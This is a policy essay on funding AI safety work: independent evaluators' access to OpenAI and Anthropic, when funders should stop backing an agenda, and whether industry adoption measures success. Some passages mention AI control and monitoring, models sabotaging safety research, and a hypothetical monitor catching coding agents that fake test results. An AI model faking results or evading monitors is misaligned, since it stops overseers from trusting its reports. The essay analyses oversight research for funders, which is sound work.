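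Critics grew more suspicious after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without seeing the evidence, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

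OpenAI replies that no standard exists for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can also see some source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The company has a fair point about security. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with fewer than 50 people that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target.

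The assessors won some protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions in public as essential to the deal. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the resulting reports list the refusals, readers will at least know what the assessors could not examine.

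### What fuller access produced at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

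METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's approved list.

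Even so, METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, left out most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the opening note, Anthropic had removed it under a right to cut any non-public information. That right was much broader than the one Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic explained that the missing material could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern for a company that also wants the industry to slow down, but the removal means that readers have to trust METR's judgment where they can't check it.

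### Why METR refuses company money

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it won't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or gifts made at their direction. It didn't charge OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's reason is that an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests may soften a report to keep a client, and readers may suspect this even when it hasn't happened.

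Koivula and Tlaie point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud in its accounts. They add that research on financial auditing finds such incentives push auditors towards results that management likes. METR's rule on donations from AI company employees is likely to cost it more in future, because stock-market listings by AI companies are expected to create a great deal of charitable wealth, and METR has refused in advance much of what their current staff might give.

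By the definition used earlier, METR's free work is partly a product subsidy. Anthropic pays Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to embed evaluators, so at least one developer will pay for work similar to what METR's donors provide for free. But donors also fund METR's assessments to give the public reason to believe the results, so a paid assessment isn't quite the same product. If METR charged for its reviews, donors would save money, but the reviews would lose the independence that made them worth funding.

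METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Donors could remove part of this dependence by paying for the computing at market prices, but only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models. METR seems to have gone more than a year without such access after the first half of 2023, and Anthropic could withdraw the laptops as easily as it issued them. Refusing company money therefore protects METR from losing a client, but it could still lose access to the models it studies.

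Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Both are right, so it is more useful to fix evaluators' lack of authority than their social ties, because a law can give them a right of access but can't quickly create experts who have no friends in the industry.

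Gyges also suspects that embedding METR could help companies evade real oversight. The White House accord of September 2026 partly supports this worry, because it encourages companies to work with outside evaluators but leaves the companies to police themselves. There is also evidence against it, since state lawmakers have started to write independent evaluators into law.

### Who may pay next

AI companies are the most obvious funders of these evaluations, but also the least trusted. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent and no settled system for funding evaluators existed. Accenture also has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, which neither company's press release mentioned. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

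Koivula and Tlaie propose such a pool. Each leading company would pay about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million a year per company, close to what large listed firms pay for a financial audit, so four companies would provide $40 million to $200 million a year. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that none grew too attached to one developer. Persuading companies to join would be difficult, because any company that stayed out would save the money and avoid the scrutiny.

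Laws could require companies to undergo outside evaluation. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Illinois also has an audit law, and Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license verifiers to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped to draft it, argues that without government oversight evaluators would come to depend on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Audit laws create customers for evaluators, but if each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, they also recreate the financial dependence that METR's rule avoids.

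Governments already provide a little funding. The UK institute has donated to METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Governments have legal powers that charities lack, but a government that wants its AI companies to beat their rivals may not welcome a critical report on them.

Donors will probably remain important for work that none of these payers would order. No developer commissions tests of a rival's downloadable model, like those METR ran on DeepSeek and Qwen, and few would pay for an assessment that compares four companies and lets the assessor choose the questions. Donors have much less reason to fund the routine tests that every frontier developer now runs before a release.

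## Deciding when to stop funding an agenda

The general rule is to stop funding an agenda when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Routine capability tests are an easy case because every frontier developer now runs them, but most agendas are harder to judge. A company's entry makes it likely that the money would do more good elsewhere but doesn't prove it, since the company may be working on a different part of the problem or may drop the work within a year. A funder may also have reason to leave an agenda that no company has adopted, if it finds a better use for the money.

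### A $5 million grant before and after companies arrive

Suppose a foundation pays $5 million a year for a team and reviews the grant every year. The team would bring about adoption at a rate of 0.25 a year, and other researchers would do so at a rate of 0.1. One more year of funding makes a difference only if somebody succeeds during that year. Otherwise the wait afterwards is as long as it would have been without the grant. The speedup is therefore the figure from the simplest model multiplied by the chance of a success within the year:

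Speedup from one year's grant = (1 − e^(−(a + b))) × (1/a − 1/(a + b))

Here a is everyone else's rate and b is the team's. When a is 0.1, the grant brings adoption forward by 2.1 years. If three companies then each hire a team as good as the funded one, and the three teams work independently, a rises to 0.85. If they all try the same approach, they may add only as much as one team, and a rises to 0.35. The last row shows the foundation's best alternative, another agenda where a similar team would cost the same and other researchers work at a rate of 0.2.

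| Situation | Everyone else's rate | Speedup from one year's grant | Speedup per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the companies arrive | 0.1 | 2.1 years | 154 days |
| After, with three similar company teams | 0.35 | 6 months | 39 days |
| After, with three independent company teams | 0.85 | 2 months | 13 days |
| Best alternative agenda | 0.2 | 1 year | 73 days |

The foundation was right to fund the first agenda before the companies arrived, and should move its money once they have, even if their teams duplicate each other's work. This assumes that a year of earlier use is worth the same in both agendas. If it were worth six times as much in the first, perhaps because that method guards against a catastrophe and the alternative against a nuisance, the foundation should keep funding the first agenda.

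The calculation also treats one company's success as success for every developer. If each company keeps its method secret, other developers still have to wait, so the grant is worth more than the table shows.

### Which parts companies have taken

Companies rarely take over a whole agenda, so a funder can often stop funding part of one and continue funding the rest. For example, companies use interpretability research and investors fund it, but some of it still has no source of money besides philanthropy.

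Companies are best placed to develop methods that need the largest models. OpenAI made this point when it explained its gift to the Alignment Project, and said independent researchers often find such work difficult to explore. OpenAI has an interest in that division of labour, but the cost of computing supports its argument. Some approaches also become crowded before others. In its 2025 technical call, *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving asked applicants who wanted to find the concepts inside a model to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate components. Sparse autoencoders were then the most widely studied approach, so the funder was steering people away from a crowded method while still funding the agenda.

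Public datasets are weaker candidates for handing off to AI companies, because a company can use a private test as easily as a public one, and publishing a test helps its competitors. Coefficient Giving says it recommended $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four, for Epoch AI, which publishes benchmarks and data on AI progress.

Replication has even less commercial appeal, since a company gains little by checking a rival's claims. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's work on Claude's activations without access to Claude, but a grant could pay them to try the same kind of tool on models that anyone can download. Work on problems without customers, such as whether a model would sabotage safety research, also tends to depend on donors.

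Companies now train some newcomers to the field. But The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reported that OpenAI announced the fellowship after closing three teams concerned with safety or its mission in under two years. A donor who closed a training programme because companies had started their own would be relying on company budgets that can change every quarter.

### Signs that adoption will last

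A funder can look for evidence that a company would find it hard to stop using a method.

| Question | Lasting adoption | Fragile adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the method? | Several companies | One team at one company |
| Who protects its budget? | A regular budget line with its own staff | One senior sponsor |
| What can outsiders check? | Published use on successive models | An announcement of plans |
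| What if the company stops? | It breaks a law | It breaks a voluntary pledge |

Dangerous-capability evaluations do well on most of these questions. AI control does worse, because the clearest evidence of regular use comes from Anthropic alone and no law requires it. Budgets are the hardest to observe from outside the companies, though job advertisements and the number of staff named on a company's papers give some indication.

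A company's published use of research is also weaker evidence when the company writes its own rules. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its scaling policy, although it continued testing its models.

### The Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort and chose Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to lead it. The team planned to work on scalable oversight and automated interpretability, and to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. A charitable funder could easily have concluded that OpenAI had taken over this research.

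OpenAI's team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips, although its use never came near 20 percent. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

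Nobody had settled how to count the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. Even on a generous reading, the pledge was smaller than it seemed, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year and the company had spread the pledge evenly over four years, the team's share would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to 0.6 percent in the fourth.

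The team also depended on Sutskever, who Kahn's sources thought was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. He voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. But one of the sources said the computing shortages began before the vote, so even an influential sponsor may not have been enough.

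Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

There is a case for what OpenAI did. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them separate. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence over it than a separate team does. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said they wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. The team had also published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But outsiders couldn't tell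 how much of the research continued after the move, and a funder needs to know that before withdrawing.

OpenAI later also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web calls the Mission Alignment team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a seven-person team whose job was to promote the company's stated mission, which is quite different from Superalignment's work.

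In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This is less alarming for a funder of evaluations than the closure of the Superalignment team was for a funder of scalable oversight, because California law still requires OpenAI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, even without the Preparedness team.

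Judged by the questions in the table, Superalignment looked fragile from the start. It was a single team at one company, with one powerful sponsor, a voluntary pledge and a plan. It was also a research programme, not a method that OpenAI regularly used.

### Leaving early and staying late

Suppose the foundation in the example can't tell whether the three companies will keep their independent teams. If they do, another year's grant brings adoption forward by two months, while the same grant would speed up the alternative agenda by a year, so staying loses ten months of speedup. If the companies soon disband their teams, the grant brings adoption forward by 2.1 years, so leaving loses 1.1 years. The foundation should then leave only if it thinks the companies are more than 57 percent likely to keep their teams.

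The foundation should be more confident before it stops funding a team that would be hard to rebuild. If reassembling the team would take an extra year, stopping by mistake does about twice as much harm, and the foundation should want to be 73 percent sure that stopping is right. Researchers who have taken permanent jobs elsewhere may not come back at all.

The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear policy is an example of bad timing. The foundation had long been one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, but by 2021 it had decided to leave the field. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the risk of nuclear war became an urgent concern again while organisations that had relied on MacArthur were looking for other money. The foundation couldn't have predicted the date of the invasion, but it could have known that there were few obvious replacements among private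 donors for a funder of its size, which was a reason for caution.

Grants made too late are harder to notice, because the grantee keeps producing good work. The most likely example in AI safety is some of Coefficient Giving's spending on capability evaluations. This spending made up most of its technical safety grants for much of 2024, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun their own tests. By early 2025 Coefficient had opened a separate call for better capability evaluations. Its grants for tests that companies were already building probably came too late, but METR's continued dependence on donors suggests that grants for independent evaluators did not.

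Funders may be biased towards continuing to fund an agenda because the losses from stopping are easier to see than the losses from continuing. A grantee that loses its money will complain, while the team that could have used the money on another agenda may never have formed.

### Ways to leave

The simplest way to prepare to stop funding an agenda is to give every grant an end date, so that the funder can reconsider without breaking a promise. Coefficient Giving's governance *Request for Proposals* describes a typical first grant as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal after more evidence of success.

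If the funder decides to stop, the team needs notice. A year gives it time to approach companies and other donors, but its best people may leave as soon as they hear. The funder can limit this with a final grant that pays them to finish specific work, such as documenting the code and publishing the data. The funder can also taper its support. A team on $5 million a year might get $3 million the next year and $1 million the year after, which lets it drop the work that companies have taken over and keep the rest.

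A foundation can use matching grants to test whether anyone else wants the work. It offers a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a limit, and lets the team shrink if nobody else gives. This suits a shared dataset better than an independent evaluator, because an evaluator might find it easiest to raise matching money from the companies it evaluates.

An evaluator that refuses company money might instead need an endowment. To cover the $15 million METR sought for its work in 2026, an endowment paying out 4 percent a year would need $375 million, which is more than Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Endowments also spend slowly, and Coefficient argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to grow. If a team has a product, finding a buyer costs the charity less, but it carries the dangers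 already seen in conversions to companies.

The best-known handover of this kind went to governments. The Rockefeller Foundation began a crop research programme in Mexico in 1943, and in 1960 it and the Ford Foundation founded the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. By the end of the 1960s they were supporting several international centres, which were coming to need more money than the two foundations could provide. In 1971 the World Bank and United Nations agencies helped to set up CGIAR, a group of governments, development agencies and foundations that would finance the centres together. Both foundations remained members, so they could reduce their share without making the centres depend on a single new funder.

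Poor farmers could not pay much for new crops, so the foundations needed public money more than company money. The Alignment Project already pools government, company and charitable funds in a similar way. However, its organisers have no second round planned, and a foundation cannot safely hand an agenda to a pool until the pool has lasted beyond its first grants.

The funder should also write down what would lead it to resume funding. A hypothetical foundation might resume if fewer than two frontier developers report using the method on their latest models, or if the largest company team working on it loses half its staff within a year. Resuming is easier if the code and data still work, so the foundation might keep paying $250,000 a year, a twentieth of its original grant, for someone to maintain them.

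### What AI safety funders have done

Coefficient closed its technical call to new applications on the published April 2025 deadline but accepted revised proposals and a few late ones until July. It warned late applicants that replies would be slow because its staff had mostly moved on to other stages of the project. It gave no indication that companies had taken over the 21 research areas.

Coefficient ended its governance call in January 2026, citing staff capacity, though it still expected to increase its giving to AI governance that year. It had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely but decided to spend more staff time looking for critical gaps and filling them itself. Project Tailwind takes the same approach.

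According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the funder announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It contacted applicants to its call on AI for forecasting and reasoning and promised to review their proposals, but expected to support fewer than planned. The announcement gave no reason, and applicants who had planned around the original budget had little warning.

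ARIA, a government agency, is the clearest example of a funder stopping because it expected companies to do the work. It cancelled its £18 million strand before paying for the research, based on a forecast of company progress rather than evidence that companies had adopted anything.

Coefficient calls staff time the main limit on its growth, and it expects to keep refusing good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. When deciding whether to stop funding an agenda, a funder short of staff time should compare what its next hour would achieve, as well as its next dollar. Suppose that renewing a $5 million grant takes 20 hours, while finding a founder for a new $5 million project takes 200. The new project must do ten times as much good to match the renewal per hour, so the funder may sensibly renew a grant that it would end if it compared only the good done per dollar.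 It may also renew out of convenience, and hiring another grantmaker would make it easier to tell which reason applies.

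## Judging success by industry adoption

After a funder stops paying for a research agenda, it has to decide whether the money did any good. Because the strategy aims at adoption, the obvious measure is whether frontier developers now use the method. This measure works well for a monitor or a capability test but badly for research that companies would need only if their current methods failed.

### The case for counting adoption

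A better training method protects people only once a frontier developer trains a model with it. Adoption is also easier to check than most claims about safety. Readers of a system card can see whether the company tested its model for sabotage, but they can't observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

The prospect of adoption also keeps researchers in touch with real systems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that many alignment researchers do theory with little connection to actual models. Nora Ammann, of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, ran into this problem at PIBBSS, a nonprofit she co-founded that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. After two years she wasn't entirely happy with its research output. In a reply to the essay *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote that it is hard to tell from theory alone whether research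 is making progress. An engineer who has to make a method work on a commercial model learns much sooner whether the work is progressing.

Even so, the field's largest funder doesn't judge success only by company use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives nine examples of successful grantmaking. Only one describes tools regularly used to test models before release. The tools are the benchmarks Cybench (for cyberattacks) and LAB-Bench (for biological risks), and the adopters named are national safety institutes. The other examples include public data on AI progress, policy research on hardware, and training courses. Coefficient wrote the article to attract donors, so it presumably chose the results it is proudest of.

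### What the measure leaves out

A company may adopt the part of a research agenda that helps sell its product and ignore the hard part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that competition should make companies invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that companies neglect the research needed to anticipate rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their capability tests. A funder that judges success by adoption will tend to reward work on ordinary accidents, where companies needed the least help.

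Published research shows a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. The universities' share was only 6 percent, so commercial motives can't explain the whole gap.

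Adoption is also weak evidence that a method is good. One expert quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought it very problematic that people trust AI companies for employing the best scientists, when those companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. A widely used method could even do harm. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that capability evaluations, the clearest success when judged by adoption, make outsiders show that a model is dangerous instead of making the company show that it is safe.

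Some research succeeds by informing governments. Open Philanthropy called for better capability tests on the grounds that governments, regulators and the public need reliable measurements. Redwood's work on AI control has spread to the UK AI Security Institute, which Coefficient counts as a success. The charity Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, and the government body CAISI has adopted the coalition's format for comparing test results. But the grant pays for a public dashboard, so Founders Pledge can't claim credit for the format.

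Other research succeeds by showing that a popular method doesn't work. Studies that found unlearning fails to remove dangerous knowledge made companies less likely to adopt it for that purpose, so they would score zero or worse on adoption, although they may have stopped a regulator from accepting unlearning as a safeguard. The finding that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability would score poorly for the same reason.

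### Research as insurance

The most serious objection to judging research by industry adoption is that some research is meant for situations that may never arise. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation by someone at MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers. The donor thought that much of the exploratory research PIBBSS supports was unlikely to prove useful, but that it could be critical in a few bad cases, for example if AI systems couldn't help solve alignment or if their abilities grew very abruptly. Slow research would also have time to become useful if powerful AI arrived later than expected.

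The donor thought MATS's mixture of basic and applied research was the better strategy overall. The case for PIBBSS was that AI companies and MATS already covered the more likely futures, so an additional dollar could do more in a neglected one. Delaney and colleagues similarly argued that funders in general should make different bets from the companies.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which it published with its 2026 gift to the Alignment Project, calls for research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". It adds that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry. The Alignment Project's organisers think today's methods are likely insufficient for future systems. OpenAI's £5.6 million is tiny compared with its spending on its own models, so the gift is weak evidence of how likely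 it thinks today's methods are to fail. But a company that pays for research outside its own plans can hardly regard its own adoption of that research as the only sign of success.

Research meant as insurance against the failure of today's alignment methods is worth funding now only if it would be too late to start once the need became obvious. If those methods failed gradually, companies would notice and could fund alternatives themselves. Early philanthropic funding would then provide only a head start, as it would for any other agenda. The case for early funding is strongest when the research takes many years and the failure would come with little warning.

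A funder also needs a way to tell useful insurance from work that leads nowhere. Ammann suggested grading an "Idea Readiness Level", modeled on the scales engineers use for new technology. PIBBSS would take ideas from levels 1 to 3 up to levels 5 to 7, where they have enough evidence to persuade other researchers. Adam Scholl, a commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industry around them. Neither had evidence for how long a funder should wait, but a theory that makes no testable prediction after several years is a poor candidate for further funding.

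### When grantees know how funders will judge them

Suppose a foundation starts with ten grants for near-term tools and ten for insurance research. Nine in ten of the tools reach regular use before the first review, but only one in twenty of the insurance projects does. If the foundation renews only what companies have adopted, it will keep nine tools on average and usually drop all the insurance projects, without having decided to abandon that half of its strategy.

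Researchers will probably adjust their work before the review. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) describes how national assessments of university research push academics towards safe, conventional papers. Its two authors, both directors of research, admit telling young colleagues to build up their publications before attempting adventurous work. They dislike the system and so may overstate its effects, but it is fairly persuasive that they gave advice against their own convictions.

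The evidence from biology is better. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants with short review cycles and fixed deliverables. The institute's scientists wrote high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research. They also wrote more papers that were hardly cited, which Myers and Tham read as a sign of a riskier strategy. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers need to believe they won't be punished for short-term failure. The institute's grants were also larger and longer, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to reserve DARPA-style exams for engineering projects and give exploratory researchers more time.

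In AI safety, one funder's preferences can have the same effect as a formal measure of success. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* describes strategy meetings its writer attended, where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, and warns that a single programme officer can virtually decide whether a grantee survives. The PIBBSS donor worried that the organisation was moving towards mainstream interpretability, where money was easier to find. Teixeira answered that its central aim was still to develop new concepts, free from pressure for short-term uses. Ammann attributed the change to the need for contact with real systems. An organisation can sincerely believe in a change that also suits its funders, so outsiders can't easily tell why it happened.

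### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values those pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. Critics expect more of the money to go to research Anthropic welcomes, such as evaluations that feed into its policies, than to groups that want to stop the company. Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

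Critics also point to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of its scaling policy, and is married to one of its co-founders. He has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. That view is defensible, since companies resist measures that delay them, but it is also what one would expect from someone whose employer is competing with other AI companies.

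Judging success by adoption makes this problem worse. Companies adopt work they welcome, so a donor who relies on this measure will favour such work even without meaning to protect an investment. Research that would mainly delay a profitable release will look like a failure, even though safety may require the delay.

Coefficient's chief executive, Berger, has rejected the charge, telling Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Most of Coefficient's money still comes from a Facebook fortune, and the organization has publicly asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A funder may also turn down a campaign for a pause only because it expects the campaign to fail, so Elmore's complaint is weak evidence about research grants.

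Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher quoted by Transformer, would welcome Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, since they know it better than anyone. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which shows that an evaluator can protect its independence, but this can't change which other organisations wealthy AI company staff fund. When Transformer looked, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research nonprofit FAR AI had no published rule on gifts from employees of frontier developers. One way to test the charge would be to track over several years whether researchers who call for binding limits on AI companies gain funding as fast as those whose work supports voluntary policies.

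### A graded scale

A yes-or-no record of adoption hides large differences. A five-step scale shows more of them, and the table applies it to two agendas.

| Step | Evidence | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cited | Company researchers mention the method | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Tried | A company reports an experiment on its own model | Yes | Yes, on GPT-4 in early 2023 |
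| 3. Used routinely | Companies report using it on successive models | Yes, at Anthropic | Yes, at every frontier developer |
| 4. Able to delay a release | A written rule, or a known case | No public rule | Written into policies, but Anthropic has weakened its rule |
| 5. Required by outsiders | A law, regulator or insurer asks for it | No | Partly, in California and the EU |

Adoption, as used so far, begins at step 3. Interpretability reached that step in 2026. Evaluations got further because company policies tied them to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those policies.

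The last two steps don't always come in order. A law can require a company to run a test whose result changes nothing, and a company can let a test delay a release without any law requiring it. A funder should therefore record legal requirements separately from effects on release decisions. If the two were combined, the new audit laws would hide the weakening of Anthropic's pledge.

A grant should also get credit only for adoption of the particular method it funded. Google DeepMind's use of low-compute probes against cyber misuse doesn't count as success for a project that tries to read a model's long-term goals, though both are interpretability work.

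### A scorecard with four entries

A scorecard can have four entries. The first is adoption depth, measured on the scale. The second is the speedup, given as a range of years. The third is the risk addressed, which covers how much harm the method prevents in a year and whether customers would have noticed the fault anyway. The last is the method's value if no company ever adopts it.

The last entry has a precedent. In 2001 a National Research Council committee reviewed $22.3 billion of energy research that the US Department of Energy had funded since 1978, according to Physics Today. The National Academies' *Framework for the Study* describes how the committee sorted the results into three columns. Realised benefits came from finished technologies that made commercial sense. Options benefits came from finished technologies that might become worthwhile if, for example, fuel prices rose or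 pollution rules tightened. Everything else of value, including lessons from failed projects, counted as knowledge.

The options column is close to the insurance argument, and the committee found important options for a different but possible future. To avoid overstating the department's success, it compared each technology with the best available alternative, even if few people used that alternative yet, and usually refused to count lucky by-products. The knowledge column is loose enough to excuse almost any failure, so a foundation that copies it should name the likely users of the knowledge before making the grant.

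### Two grants that adoption ranks the wrong way round

Suppose a foundation spends $5 million on a monitor that catches coding agents faking their test results. Every developer uses it within a year, but without the grant they would have built their own five months later. The monitor prevents $10 million of harm a year, so the head start is worth about $4.2 million, less than the grant.

The other grant pays for a way to supervise models that no longer reason in readable text. The foundation estimates a 20 percent chance that such models arrive soon and a 25 percent chance that the method works. If both happen, developers will have the method two years earlier than otherwise, which will prevent $100 million of harm in each of those years.

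Expected value = 0.20 × 0.25 × 2 × $100 million = $10 million

The team also writes tests that regulators can use whatever happens, worth another $1 million.

| Entry | Monitor for faked tests | Supervision without readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption depth after five years | Step 3, used routinely | Probably step 1, cited |
| Speedup | 5 months | 2 years, if companies need it and it works |
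| Risk addressed | $10M a year, in faults customers notice | $100M a year, in faults they might not |
| Value if never adopted | Almost none | $1M |
| Expected value | $4.2M | $11M |

There is a 95 percent chance that no company will be using the supervision method at the five-year review. If so, a foundation that judged projects by adoption would call the monitor a success and the supervision project a failure, even though the monitor was worth less than it cost and the supervision project was more than twice as good a bet.

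The ranking depends on the estimated 20 percent chance that models stop reasoning in readable text. If that chance were below about 6 percent, the monitor would be the better grant. No one can check such an estimate afterwards from a single case, and researchers whose work nobody uses have an incentive to call it insurance and overestimate the chance that it will be needed.

The foundation can limit this by getting the probability from forecasters with no stake in the grant, and by writing down in advance which event would make the method useful. It can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on adoption. For example, the supervision team could train a small model to reason in a form people can't read, hide a fault in it, and let outsiders check whether the method finds it. If the method repeatedly fails that test, the foundation can stop funding it, even if the future it was meant for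 still looks likely.
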